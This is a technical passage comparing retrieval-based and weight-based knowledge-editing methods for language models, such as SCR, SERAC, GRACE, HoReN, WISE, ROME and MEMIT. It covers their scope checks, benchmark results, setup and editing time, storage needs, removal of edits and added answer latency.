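Selective Contextual Reasoning, or SCR, which He and colleagues propose, gives this comparison to the language model itself. It handles each question in three steps:

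1. A version of Contriever trained further on web search queries returns the k stored sentences most similar to the question.
2. The language model receives these sentences and the question, with an instruction to return the fact that matches what the question asks. If none of them can answer it, the model should return "no relevant fact".
3. If the model picked a fact, a second prompt presents that fact and the question and asks for an answer based on the fact. Otherwise the model receives the question alone.

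For both questions about Humphrey's university, the model should pick the stored sentence in the second step and answer "University of Michigan" in the third. The birthplace question will probably retrieve the same sentence, since both name the same man, but the model can reject the sentence because it doesn't state his birthplace. The model then answers as it would have before the edit. The extra check requires a second call to the model.

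SCR needs no training, but it depends on how well the model uses the text it is given. On WikiData-counterfact, with the same store and retriever, it reproduced 52.3% of the edits with Llama-2-7B and 92.4% with the newer Llama-3.1-8B. On zsRE the two models scored almost the same, 79.8% and 78.9%, so a newer model does not always help. These scores do not separate two possible errors, since the model may reject a fact it needs or accept the fact and still give another answer.

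### SERAC: a trained classifier and a second model

SERAC, the editor that Mitchell and colleagues introduced, also stores edits as text, but it uses separate trained models to test for scope and to apply the edit. Its scope classifier g takes a stored edit z and a question x, and estimates the probability that x lies within the scope of z. SERAC finds the stored edit z* with the highest probability and applies this rule:

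answer(x) = f(x) if g(z*, x) < 0.5, and h(z*, x) otherwise

Here f is the original model, and h, called the counterfactual model, is a smaller language model that takes both the stored edit and the question as input. The Beckett question should go to f, so its answer doesn't change. The questions about Humphrey's university should go to h.

Both g and h need training before the first edit, on a collection of sample edits with questions inside and outside their scope. The classifier learns to give a probability near 1 to pairs of an edit and an in-scope question and near 0 to the other pairs, by minimizing the loss:

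−[log g(z, x_in) + log(1 − g(z, x_out))]

This training gives the classifier an advantage over a general-purpose similarity measure because the out-of-scope examples can include questions that resemble the edit, such as one about the class of a different submarine or destroyer. The classifier can learn from these examples which differences matter. The counterfactual model trains only on in-scope questions and learns to answer them from the edit.

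After this preparation, adding an edit means appending a line to the store. The order of edits does not matter, whereas with ROME a later correction can partly undo an earlier one. Neither g nor h uses the original model's weights, so an operator can attach the same pair to another model. When Mitchell and colleagues did this with several sizes of T5, a family of Google language models, the scores barely changed.

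The researchers tried two kinds of classifier. One computes separate embeddings for the edit and the question and derives the probability from the distance between them. The other processes the two texts together, so that attention can compare individual words. Joint processing requires a pass for every stored edit, but it helps when a small detail matters, such as the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 reported coronavirus deaths, which a single vector may not capture. In a fact-checking test, 7.4% of out-of-scope answers changed with joint processing, compared with 24.7% with separate embeddings, and the success rate on in-scope claims rose from 79.2% to 83.1%.

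Testing SERAC's two parts separately shows that it had more trouble deciding whether an edit applied than using it. On a question-answering test with deliberately difficult cases, the classifier recognized 98.5% of easy in-scope questions, most of them rephrasings, but only 85.5% of the hard ones, which include true-or-false versions and questions that follow logically from the edit. Given the right edit, the counterfactual model answered 98.7% of those hard questions correctly. In the fact-checking test, the classifier correctly excluded 99.3% of easy out-of-scope claims but only 70.6% of the hard ones.

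A model needs the right training to use a retrieved edit reliably. In one variant of SERAC, the original model read the edit that the classifier had found, which amounts to retrieve-and-prompt with a trained scope test. This variant produced the new answer only 48.7% of the time on the basic question-answering test, compared with 98.6% for the full system. The original model was a T5-large fine-tuned for question answering, and Mitchell and colleagues note that such models sometimes ignore retrieved text. SCR can omit the counterfactual model because it uses models trained to follow written instructions, which are better at giving precedence to a supplied fact.

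The counterfactual model answers every question that the classifier assigns to an edit, even though it may contain much less knowledge than the model it replaces. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a small model cannot generalize as well as the large one.

### GRACE: replacing a hidden state

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, which stores edits as vectors in a codebook attached to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. To insert the Humphrey edit, GRACE runs the question "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" through the model and saves the hidden state of the final token as it enters the chosen layer as the key. To make the value, GRACE replaces the layer's output at that token with a random vector and adjusts the vector by 100 steps of gradient descent until the model answers "University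 of Michigan".

When a later question reaches the layer, GRACE takes the state h of its final token and finds the nearest key kᵢ. With εᵢ as that entry's radius and vᵢ as its value, the rule is:

output = vᵢ if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ, and the layer's normal output otherwise

If the Beckett question falls outside every radius, the model computes exactly what it computed before the edit. GRACE leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the original wording of the Humphrey question reproduces its key exactly and retrieves the value stored with it.

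GRACE adjusts the radii as new edits arrive. If a new edit lies close to an old entry and requires the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old entry's radius to cover it. If it requires a different answer, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys, so that their regions don't overlap. The operator chooses only the starting radius. A larger one applies each edit to more rephrasings, but also to more unrelated questions.

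In ROME, all edits about Humphrey share a key. GRACE takes its key at the last token of the whole prompt, so edits to Humphrey's university and his birthplace can have separate entries. But the key also depends on how the question is worded.

### Why rephrased questions miss the entry

Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that GRACE performs poorly on rephrased questions because the hidden state at the final token is used to predict the next token, and training does not require questions with the same meaning to produce nearly the same state there. In their tests with Llama-2-7B on zsRE, GRACE scored 0.99 for reliability after a single edit but only 0.36 for generalization. The unedited model already scored 0.36 on the edit questions, so the edit seems to have had almost no effect on the rephrasings. The codebook held only one entry, so GRACE failed because the rephrased questions fell outside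 that entry's radius, not because it retrieved the wrong edit.

He et al. measured how far rephrased questions lay from their stored keys and found that GRACE's recommended radius did not cover them. When they raised the radius step by step from 1 to 15, generalization improved only marginally.

GRACE did better in the original experiments, but the task was easier. Hartvigsen and colleagues edited a small T5 model 3,000 times and split the phrasings of each zsRE question between editing and testing. GRACE could therefore receive several wordings of the same question and enlarge its regions accordingly. Scores on the unseen wordings rose as the edits accumulated, and were higher with a larger starting radius and with a middle layer of the model. In the later tests, the editor received each fact in a single wording, which is closer to what an operator would have.

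### How HoReN changes the lookup

*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) keeps GRACE's codebook but changes how it matches questions to keys. It combines the hidden states of the last few tokens instead of using only the final one, scales every key and query to length one, and compares them by cosine similarity. The reasoning is that the direction of a hidden state identifies the fact, while its length varies with the wording.

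Cosine similarity can separate a rephrased question from an unrelated one when distance cannot. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the stored key is (3, 4), a rephrased question produces (6, 8) and an unrelated question produces (5, 0). The rephrased question is at distance 5 from the key and the unrelated one is at about 4.5, so any radius that includes the rephrased question also includes the unrelated one. Their cosine similarities with the key are 1 and 0.6, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them.

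Real rephrasings also differ somewhat in direction. Before it applies the threshold, HoReN therefore moves the query a little toward the stored keys it most resembles. The method comes from Hopfield networks, a type of memory model that recovers a stored pattern from an imperfect version of it. With the keys as the rows of a matrix K and the query as a row q, the step is:

1. p = softmax(β qKᵀ), which turns the similarities into weights that add up to one and, for large β, favors the most similar keys
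2. q_new = pK, the weighted average of the keys, scaled to length one
3. q′ = (1 − γ)q + γq_new, again scaled to length one

HoReN uses β = 20 and γ = 0.1 and takes a single step. Suppose the codebook holds the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the threshold is 0.80, and a rephrased question has a cosine of 0.79 with the first key, so its query is about (0.79, 0.61). The keys get weights of 0.97 and 0.03, and the step turns the query toward the first key. Their cosine rises to 0.83, which is enough for a match. A query halfway between the keys, at (0.71, 0.71), gives them equal weights and doesn't move, so its cosine with each key stays below the threshold.

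In Llama-3.1-8B, after 1,000 zsRE edits, generalization was 0.07 with GRACE's comparison method, 0.33 when the vectors were scaled to length one, and 0.93 when the Hopfield step was added to the scaling. Since one step turns a query only slightly, many rephrased questions must have been just short of the threshold. Fang, Xie and Ran prove that repeating the standard Hopfield update makes any query, even one unrelated to any edit, converge to a weighted average of the stored keys, so HoReN stops after one step. Scaling the vectors matters for the same reason, and locality fell below 0.08 with the Hopfield step but without scaling.

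When HoReN finds a match, it adds the stored value to the layer's output at the last token of the prompt, whereas GRACE replaces that output. HoReN stores each key as it was before the Hopfield step, because otherwise new keys would move closer to old ones and become harder to tell apart.

HoReN is still less reliable on questions about an edited subject. On zsRE, whose locality questions are unrelated to the edits, its locality score in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.99 after 1,000 edits. On WikiBigEdit, whose locality questions share subjects and related relations with the edits, the score was between 0.63 and 0.68. Generalization was also lower there, at about 0.76. Fang, Xie and Ran attribute the decline partly to the more complicated wording of WikiBigEdit's questions. The threshold also needs tuning for each model family, and they used 0.80 to 0.85 for Llama 3 models and 0.55 to 0.60 for Qwen models.

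Facts that change more than once also cause problems. If an operator later changes Humphrey's university again, HoReN detects the conflicting answer and adds a second entry but keeps the first. The same question produces the same key, so HoReN cannot use similarity to pick the newer answer. Fang, Xie and Ran list conflicts over time among their unsolved problems.

### WISE: edits in a copied matrix

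WISE belongs partly to each family. Like MEMIT, it writes edits into a weight matrix, and like GRACE, it checks each question before it uses them. It copies W_out in one of the model's later layers and trains only the copy, W′, by gradient descent on the edits. The original matrix W stays in place. For the key k that reaches this layer, WISE measures how differently the two matrices respond:

Δ(k) = ‖(W′ − W)k‖

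If Δ(k) exceeds a threshold ε, the layer uses W′k; otherwise it uses Wk. WISE sets ε to the smallest Δ recorded for any edit.

WISE adds a second loss to keep Δ small for unrelated questions, which training the copy on the edits alone would not guarantee. The loss requires unrelated text during editing. It pushes Δ below one limit for that text and above a higher limit for the edits, and enforces a minimum gap between the two Δ values. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed this loss, locality after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B fell from 1.00 to 0.72, but reliability rose from 0.77 to 0.84.

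WISE does not compare a question with each stored edit in turn, and a rephrased question can activate the copy without lying close to one particular point. After a single edit, WISE scored 0.92 for generalization in the test where GRACE scored 0.36. But its edits share a matrix and can interfere with one another, as they do in MEMIT. To limit this interference, WISE divides the edits into groups, trains each group on a different random selection of the copy's entries, and merges the results.

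A variant called WISE-Retrieve keeps several copies and uses the one with the largest Δ. After 3,000 edits, its average over reliability, generalization and locality was 0.73. It would have been 0.82 if it had routed every question to the right copy.

He and colleagues found that routing was much less reliable when the model had to generate its answers. With the same variant on Llama-2, the correct memory handled only about 30% of the tokens. They criticized earlier tests of WISE for using teacher forcing, which can hide how an early routing error affects the rest of an answer.

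MEMOIR (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) combines a separate matrix with a record of each edit. The matrix starts at zero, and the model adds its output to that of the original W_out. For each edit, MEMOIR takes the prompt's average key, subtracts an average over unrelated prompts, finds the largest entries in the result, and applies a fixed shuffle to their positions. The shuffled positions determine which columns of the new matrix the edit may change, and MEMOIR stores this selection as a list of zeros and ones. It computes such a list for every question and looks for the stored list that overlaps with it most. If the overlap is large enough, the model uses the matching edit's columns, so a rephrased question can draw on the same columns as the original wording even if its own list differs slightly. If the overlap is too small, the model uses only the original matrix.

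## The time and memory needed to make, keep and remove edits

An editor that keeps facts as text can add the Humphrey edit in less than a hundredth of a second. ROME takes 4 to 12 seconds to write such an edit into a model's weights, and it first needs a key covariance matrix, which originally took hours to compute. A text store grows with every fact, but it takes several hundred thousand facts to fill two gigabytes.

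### Setup before the first edit

Computing the key covariance matrix requires running a large sample of Wikipedia text through the model. Gupta and colleagues timed this step on a single Nvidia A6000, a graphics card with 48 GB of memory, using the original sample of about 44 million tokens per layer. One layer took about 1.5 hours in GPT-2 XL, 6 hours in GPT-J and 8 hours in Llama-2-7B. The total for all the layers MEMIT edits was 36 hours in GPT-J, which has six such layers, and about 40 hours in Llama-2-7B.

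Meng and colleagues describe the same step as using 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. This is consistent with the figure of 44 million tokens if each sample is a passage, averaging 440 tokens.

These totals assume a separate run for each layer. Text passes through the earlier layers to reach the later ones, so software that recorded the keys at all six layers in one run should need little more time than it would for a single layer.

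A 36-hour setup adds 3.6 hours per edit if spread over ten edits and 13 seconds per edit if spread over 10,000. Even 13 seconds is several times as long as MEMIT itself takes per edit. An operator who switches to a new model also has to repeat the setup, because the keys depend on the model's weights.

### The smallest sample that can work

The sample can be much smaller. Gupta and colleagues derived a lower limit from the matrix that MEMIT inverts. Leaving out constant factors, that matrix is a sum over P sampled keys and the keys of B new facts:

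C₀ + KKᵀ = (k₁k₁ᵀ + … + k_P k_Pᵀ) + (k′₁k′₁ᵀ + … + k′_B k′_Bᵀ)

Each product kkᵀ turns any vector into a multiple of k, so it has rank one, and a sum of n such products has rank at most n. If a key has d entries, the sum is a d × d matrix, which has an inverse only if its rank is d. At least d of the P + B keys must therefore be linearly independent. For a single edit, B is 1, so the sample must contain at least d − 1 keys, which is 6,399 for GPT-2 XL and 16,383 for GPT-J. ROME inverts C without adding the edited key, so its sample must contain at least one more key.

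An invertible matrix can still give a bad edit. In the two-by-two example from the account of ROME, suppose the sample contains only the key (2, 0). C₀ is then [[4, 0], [0, 0]], which has no inverse. Adding the edited key (1, 1) gives the invertible matrix [[5, 1], [1, 1]], and the second row of MEMIT's correction is (0, 2). The edited key now returns (1, 3), as the edit requires, and the output for (1, 0) is unchanged. But the output for (0, 1) shifts by 2, compared with 0.89 when the sample covered both directions. The formula puts the whole correction in the direction missing from the sample, as if the model didn't use it. If the model does use it, the edit damages whatever depends on that direction.

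### How many tokens are enough

Gupta and colleagues tested samples of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 times d on CounterFact, in batches of 1 to 1,024 edits. FastMEMIT is their name for MEMIT with a reduced sample. The table gives their results for single edits, in percent. They measure efficacy by comparing only the probabilities of the new and old objects, so a random choice would score about 50.

| Sample size | GPT-J efficacy | GPT-J locality | Llama-2-7B efficacy | Llama-2-7B locality |
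|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × d | 51.3 | 50.1 | 53.9 | 51.8 |
| 2 × d | 100 | 67.8 | 72.5 | 53.8 |
| 3 × d | 100 | 72.7 | 90.0 | 55.4 |
| 4 × d | 100 | 73.8 | 94.9 | 57.2 |
| 10 × d | 100 | 74.9 | 98.7 | 67.1 |
| 44 million tokens | 100 | 80.3 | 96.6 | 60.8 |

With about the minimum number of keys, both models did little better than chance. Twice that number was enough for the edits to succeed in GPT-J but not in Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, MEMIT also could not invert some of the matrices when it used small samples and batches of up to ten edits. The sampled keys were probably so correlated that fewer than d of them were independent. Gupta and colleagues solved this by adding a small regularization term before the inversion.

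The paper recommends a sample of 10 × d tokens, which is about 64,000 for GPT-2 XL, 110,000 for Llama-2-7B and 164,000 for GPT-J, or 0.15%, 0.25% and 0.37% of the original 44 million. According to the abstract, less than 0.3% of the original number is enough. The recommended samples for GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B are below that limit, but the one for GPT-J is slightly above it. At the speed of the original procedure, GPT-J would process its sample in about 80 seconds per layer, or eight minutes for all six layers.

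In GPT-J, the reduction still lowers locality after a single edit slightly, by 5.5 points. In batches of 1,024 edits the difference disappears (76.1% against 75.7%). In Llama-2-7B the smaller sample did better on both measures. Gupta and colleagues did not test sequential editing, which repeatedly relies on the same covariance matrix to protect old facts, so an operator who plans thousands of successive edits has less reason to trust the smallest samples.

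### Setup for the other editors

SERAC needs no covariance matrix, but its scope classifier and counterfactual model must be trained first. According to He and colleagues, editors of this kind often need their classifier retrained as the memory grows. SERAC's design does not require this, but a classifier trained on one kind of fact may work badly on another.

MEND, a weight editor, also does work during setup, training a separate network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change in the model's weights. He et al. had 10,000 examples from zsRE and 1,427 from WikiData-counterfact for training. Of the ten editors they compared, only MEND and WISE needed a training set.

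A text memory with a ready-made retriever needs almost no setup. The operator loads the retriever and chooses a template that turns triples into sentences. The same store works with a different language model because its embeddings come from the retriever. They need recomputing only if the retriever changes.

### Time per edit

The table gives the time per edit in seconds from three studies. Meng and colleagues timed 10,000 edits together, so their figures in the table are totals divided by 10,000.

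| Method | Meng and colleagues, GPT-J | He and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Ren and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 4.42 | 12.0 | – |
| MEMIT | 2.68 | 9.7 | – |
| AlphaEdit | – | 16.1 | 14.07 |
| MEND | 0.01 | 0.28 | – |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.17 | 2.7 | – |
| GRACE | – | 4.3 | – |
| WISE | – | 21.2 | – |
| SCR | – | – | 0.00 |

ROME took 12.29 hours to make the 10,000 edits, and MEMIT took 7.44. Computing MEMIT's target vectors by gradient descent took 6.54 of those hours, or about 2.4 seconds per fact. Solving for the weights to insert the vectors took only 0.90 hours, or about 0.3 seconds per fact.

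Meng and colleagues computed the targets one after another, although none depends on another. Ten cards that each took a tenth of the facts would finish the targets in about 39 minutes and the whole job in about an hour and a half. The total card time would stay the same, but processing several facts together on one card, which the paper suggests, could reduce it too. ROME cannot divide its work this way, because each edit starts from the weights the previous one left.

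According to Meng and colleagues, inverting the large matrix is the most expensive step of the insertion. In GPT-J this matrix has 16,384 rows and columns whether the batch contains one fact or 10,000. A batch shares the cost of the six inversions, one per layer, while a single edit bears all of it. For small batches the algebra offers a cheaper route, because the same correction equals

D = R(λI + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

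An editor using this form could compute C⁻¹ once, during setup, and would then need to invert only a matrix with one row per fact in the batch.

SCR's time per edit rounds to 0.00 seconds because SCR only adds a sentence to a store. The group that developed SCR reported this figure, which may leave out the time the retriever takes to compute an embedding. AlphaEdit takes 14.07 seconds per edit, or 3.9 hours for a thousand edits. Even if the embedding took 10 milliseconds, AlphaEdit would take about 1,400 times as long as SCR.

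Ren and colleagues observe that methods that edit text are the fastest, followed by those that edit embeddings, hidden states and then parameters. GRACE and ROME fit this order, with GRACE taking about a third as long as ROME. GRACE runs 100 steps of gradient descent and ROME at most 20, but ROME is probably slower because at every step it processes the prompt with 20 different passages placed before it. WISE was the slowest of the ten methods. It trains a whole matrix and processes unrelated text alongside the edits.

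Changing weights can be fast. MEND made 10,000 edits in 98 seconds once its network was trained, but at that scale the edits had almost no effect on GPT-J's answers to CounterFact prompts. Fine-tuning was also fast, but it made the model's generated text much worse.

### Why the timings differ between studies

ROME took 4.4 seconds per edit in a 6-billion-parameter model in one study and 12.0 seconds in a 7-billion-parameter model in another. Model size explains only a small part of this difference. Meng and colleagues used A6000 GPUs, Ren and colleagues used A800s, and He and colleagues do not name a GPU with their timings. AlphaEdit ran faster in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one, which suggests that hardware or software mattered more than size in that comparison.

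The reported times also cover different work. MEMIT's 2.68 seconds is an average over one batch of 10,000 facts, but He and colleagues edited one fact at a time, so each edit needed its own insertion. A reported time may or may not include generating the random passages, loading the covariance matrix from disk or copying the old weights so that the experimenter can restore them. The number of gradient steps can also vary if the software stops once the new answer is probable enough.

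Ratios within a study are therefore more informative than times in seconds. MEMIT took 61% of ROME's time in the large batch and 81% when it made single edits. A lower ratio in the batch is expected because the edits share the time spent on insertion, though the different models and software may also have contributed.

The absolute figures are still good enough for a rough estimate of workload. At the rates in the table, writing all 506,035 pairs in WikiBigEdit into a model would take one card 16 days with MEMIT in large batches, 26 days with ROME and 82 days with AlphaEdit. The changes span about five months, so all three methods could keep pace, but AlphaEdit would occupy the card for more than half of that time. This estimate doesn't cover whether the model would still work after so many edits.

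### What each method has to store

A key in GPT-J has 16,384 entries, so the covariance matrix stored for each layer has 16,384 × 16,384 entries, or about 268 million. In the common 32-bit format, each entry takes up 4 bytes and the matrix takes up 1.07 GB. The six matrices that MEMIT uses take up 6.4 GB. Each is four times the size of W_out, the weight matrix it helps to protect, because W_out has 4,096 rows instead of 16,384.

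The operator can keep the covariance matrices on disk between edits. To record each change, the operator can save ROME's correction as two vectors, which have 4,096 and 16,384 entries in GPT-J. These 20,480 numbers take up 82 KB. After 3,277 edits, saving the edited matrix takes less space than saving all the vectors.

A text embedding of the kind Contriever produces has 768 numbers and takes up about 3 KB. The sentence about Humphrey has 51 characters, so its embedding takes up about 60 times as much space as the text. The next table extends these figures to a collection as large as WikiBigEdit, counting each of its pairs as one fact. All sizes assume 32-bit numbers.

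| Stored object | Size of one | Size for 506,035 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence of about 50 characters | 51 bytes | 26 MB |
| Text embedding, 768 numbers | 3 KB | 1.6 GB |
| GRACE or HoReN entry, Llama-3.1-8B | 33 KB | up to 16.6 GB |
| ROME patch, GPT-J (optional) | 82 KB | 41 GB |
| MEMIT patch for six layers, GPT-J (optional) | 492 KB | 249 GB |
| WISE's copied matrix, Llama-3.1-8B | 235 MB | 235 MB |
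| Covariance matrix for one layer, GPT-J | 1.07 GB | 1.07 GB |

The codebook figure assumes that each entry holds a key and a value, both 4,096 numbers long, the length of a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B. It is an upper limit because not every edit creates an entry. According to Fang and colleagues, when an edit matches an existing entry and has the same answer, HoReN only adjusts that entry's value. Their largest test had 50,000 edits, which would need at most 1.6 GB.

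WISE's copy of W_out takes up the same amount of memory after one edit as after 100,000. In Llama-3.1-8B, W_out has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so the copy contains 58.72 million parameters and takes up 235 MB. Embeddings would take up less space than this copy until the store held about 76,000 facts. That number is higher for the variant of WISE that keeps several copies, because each additional copy takes up another 235 MB.

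Storage is unlikely to be the deciding factor in whether to use a text memory. Even half a million embeddings take up only about a tenth as much space as an 8-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers, and they can stay in ordinary computer memory. A codebook is harder to move off the graphics card, because the model has to compare its hidden state with the codebook's keys partway through its computation.

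### Memory on the graphics card

Making an edit usually takes more graphics-card memory than answering a question. During gradient descent, the card must hold both the model and intermediate results from the layers the gradient passes through. MEMIT then needs memory to store and invert a covariance matrix. Meng and colleagues could edit GPT-J on one 48 GB card. For the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, they needed at least two cards, one with 48 GB for the model and a slightly smaller one for the editing method.

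This memory requirement can rule out a method. He and colleagues omitted results for MEMIT on Llama-3.1-8B and AlphaEdit on Mistral-7B because the programs ran out of memory. PMET, a method related to MEMIT that also takes attention into account, also failed on Llama-3.1-8B.

Longer keys may have contributed to the failures. Keys in both models have 14,336 entries, compared with 11,008 in Llama-2-7B, which makes the covariance matrix 1.7 times as large. But key length cannot be the whole explanation, because MEMIT ran on Mistral and AlphaEdit ran on Llama-3.1. Ren and colleagues also later ran MEMIT on Llama-3.1-8B with A800 cards. The failures therefore reflect a particular combination of software and hardware, not a firm limit of the methods.

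Adding a fact to a text store needs no gradient descent, so a GPU that can run the model and the retriever is enough. Ren and colleagues measured SCR's memory use on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 and with 1,000 stored facts. SCR used 31,123 MB when it retrieved one fact per question and about 31,177 MB when it retrieved ten. The extra 54 MB probably comes from the longer prompt. Most of the total must be the language model, since 8 billion parameters stored as 32-bit numbers take up about 32 GB.

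The number of stored facts changed the total memory by at most 1 MB. This confirms that a small store takes up almost no memory, but the test added only 900 embeddings, which take up less than 3 MB and would hardly show in a total of 31 GB. For a large store the calculation is a better guide. It gives another 1.6 GB for half a million facts if the operator keeps the embeddings on the card.

### Removing an edit

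An operator may need to remove an edit because it was wrong, the fact has changed again or a customer has withdrawn the information. With a text memory, the operator deletes the sentence and its embedding. When someone next asks about Humphrey's university, retrieval finds nothing and the model answers "Trinity College", as it did before the edit. The deletion doesn't affect any other stored fact, so the operator also has to delete duplicates and any facts derived from the deleted one, such as a sentence saying that Humphrey lived in Ann Arbor.

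*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory mechanisms for language models, draws the same contrast in general terms. External stores allow explicit deletion and versioning, and they best support tracing where a fact came from and logging deletions. Memory in a model's parameters is harder to localize, and correcting it may take another edit or retraining. The survey does not measure how long either kind of removal takes, but the way ROME and MEMIT work allows an estimate.

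If the Humphrey edit was the last ROME edit, the operator can subtract its patch to recover the earlier matrix. With 16-bit numbers, rounding may leave small differences, so it is safer to save the matrix before the edit and restore it afterwards. A 32-bit copy of W_out in GPT-J takes up 268 MB, and copies of the six matrices that MEMIT changes take up 1.6 GB. Restoring a copy is quick but also discards every edit made since it was saved.

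Subtracting an earlier patch is riskier, because ROME calculated the later ones on top of it. In the two-by-two example, the first edit added (0.4, 1.6) to the second row of the matrix. The second edit required the key (0, 1) to return (0, 1), so ROME added (0, −1.6) to that row, which cancelled part of the first edit and left the row at (0.4, 1). If the operator now subtracts the first patch, the row becomes (0, −0.6) and the key (0, 1) returns (0, −0.6), so removing the first edit also breaks the second. Keys in a real model overlap much less, so the error would usually be smaller, but the operator would have to test the remaining edits to know how large it is.

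The alternative is to go back to the original weights and make all the other edits again. After 10,000 ROME edits to GPT-J, this would take about 12 hours. MEMIT's target vectors depend only on the unedited model, so an operator who has saved them can drop one fact and insert the other 9,999 in a single batch. This would take about 54 minutes at the speed Meng and colleagues measured. The saved vectors for 10,000 facts take up only 164 MB. This method works only if the edits were made in one batch or the operator is willing to merge them into one. Targets computed on an already edited model would not be valid for the original.

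Editing the fact back to its old answer is quicker, taking 3 to 16 seconds, but it adds another change to the already changed weights instead of removing the earlier edit. Only the tested wordings are sure to return to the old answer.

The other editors lie between these cases. An operator can delete an entry from GRACE's codebook without changing the model, but if GRACE reduced a neighboring entry's radius to make room, that radius stays small unless someone restores it. In HoReN, two edits with the same answer can share an entry, and deleting it removes both. HoReN also has trouble with facts that change more than once, but an operator who keeps track of the entries can avoid this by deleting the outdated one. With WISE, an operator can discard all the edits at once by deleting the copied matrix, but removing a single edit would require retraining the copy on the others.

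### Keeping several versions

Some operators need different edits for different users. Suppose a company serves 100 customers with GPT-J, and each customer has 1,000 facts of its own. With a text memory, all the customers can share one model, which takes up 12 GB in 16-bit numbers. The embeddings take up about 3 MB per customer, or 0.3 GB for all 100.

A hundred complete edited models would take up 1.2 TB. The company could save most of that space by keeping one shared copy of the unchanged weights and storing only each customer's edited matrices. With MEMIT, these matrices take up about 0.8 GB per customer in 16-bit numbers, or 81 GB for all hundred. ROME changes only one matrix per model, so it needs 13 GB.

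Shared weights also make the service easier to run, because a server can process questions from several customers together if they go through the same matrices. With edited copies, the server has to keep each customer's matrices in GPU memory or load them when a question arrives, and it must run the edited layers separately for each customer. It could instead keep the original matrix and apply each customer's patches as a separate calculation. That would save space if there were few patches, but it would add work to every token, and the main attraction of weight editing is that it avoids such work.

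One advantage of giving each customer a separately edited copy is that the copy cannot reveal other customers' facts, because it never received them. With a shared model, a mistake in the software that chooses which store to search could put one customer's facts into another customer's prompt.

A text store can hold both "Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister" and the sentence that replaced it in July 2024, each with its dates, and a filter can select the one that was true on a given date. A weight-edited model gives one current answer, so to reproduce the system's answers at each of WikiBigEdit's eight time steps, an operator using MEMIT on GPT-J would need eight sets of edited matrices, about 13 GB in total in 32-bit numbers, and would have to load the right set before querying the model.

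## The time and tokens needed to answer a question

Weight editing leaves the time per answer unchanged, while retrieval-based editing adds work to every question. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, the added time ranged from about 0.07 seconds for HoReN to 0.84 seconds for SCR. Most of SCR's extra time is probably spent generating text before the answer.

### What takes time

The time for one answer has up to four parts:

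1. **Retrieval.** The editor embeds the question and searches its store.
2. **Reading the prompt.** The language model processes the question, any retrieved facts and any instructions.
3. **Generating the answer.** The model produces the output one token at a time.
4. **Extra model calls.** Each of these has its own prompt to read and its own output to generate.

A weight-edited model needs only the second and third parts, and its prompt contains only the question. Retrieve-and-prompt needs the first three, and SCR needs all four.

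The usual estimate of the computation is two operations per parameter for each token, because the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running sum. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token, whether it reads the token or writes it. The estimate leaves out the part of attention that compares a token with all the earlier ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, this part takes about half a million operations per earlier token, which adds 0.3% to the estimate after a prompt of 100 tokens and 45% after one of 13,600 tokens, about the length of a thousand stored facts.

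The time needed depends on whether tokens are in the prompt or the output, as well as on the number of operations. The model can process all the prompt tokens in one pass because they are available from the start. Each output token needs a separate pass because it depends on the token before it. In every pass, the graphics card has to read all the weights from its memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic when the card handles one question at a time. Prompt tokens share a single reading of the weights, so a sentence in the prompt takes far less time than a sentence of output.

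### The latency test

Ren and colleagues timed both kinds of editor on Llama-3.1-8B with zsRE edits, using greedy decoding and a fixed output of 50 tokens. After AlphaEdit had changed the weights, an answer took 0.83 seconds, whether there were 100 or 1,000 edits. That is 16.6 milliseconds per output token, close to the time the hardware needs to read all the weights once. The weights take up 32 GB in 32-bit numbers, and the study's A800 cards can read about 2 terabytes per second, so one reading takes about 16 milliseconds.

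When retrieving three facts per question, SCR took 1.67 seconds with 100 stored facts and 1.75 seconds with 1,000. The table lists SCR's time in seconds for different values of k, the number of facts retrieved.

| Stored facts | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 1.70 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.74 | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1.81 |

Raising k from 1 to 10 added 0.08 seconds with the smaller store and 0.07 seconds with the larger one. Some of this may be noise, since with 1,000 facts SCR was slightly faster at k = 5 than at k = 1. If each fact is about 14 tokens long, the nine extra facts added roughly 120 tokens to the prompt. Each of these tokens would then have taken about 0.6 milliseconds, while an output token took more than 25 times as long.

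These figures suggest that SCR takes twice as long mainly because it calls the model twice. Two outputs of 50 tokens would take 1.66 seconds, which leaves only 0.01 seconds with 100 facts, or 0.09 with 1,000, for retrieval and longer prompts. This is an inference, because Ren and colleagues did not time the two calls separately. They attribute the higher overhead of such methods mainly to retrieval or longer inputs. But longer inputs can explain little of the extra time, given how small the effect of k was. Retrieval could explain it only if it took about 0.8 seconds regardless of the store's size, because a store ten times as large added at most 0.08 seconds. That seems unlikely because Contriever has about 110 million parameters, so embedding a short question takes fewer operations than generating a single token with the language model.

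SCR's first call only has to return the matching fact, which takes about 14 tokens, or the words "no relevant fact". The almost exact doubling suggests that it generated all 50 tokens anyway. If so, the test overstates SCR's extra time in ordinary use, because a first call that stopped after the fact would spend about 0.23 seconds on output. The next table shows the effect of stopping there for answers of different lengths, at 16.6 milliseconds per output token and without the time for retrieval and reading the prompts.

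| Length of the answer | One call | Two calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens ("University of Michigan") | 0.05 s | 0.28 s | 5.7 |
| 50 tokens | 0.83 s | 1.06 s | 1.3 |
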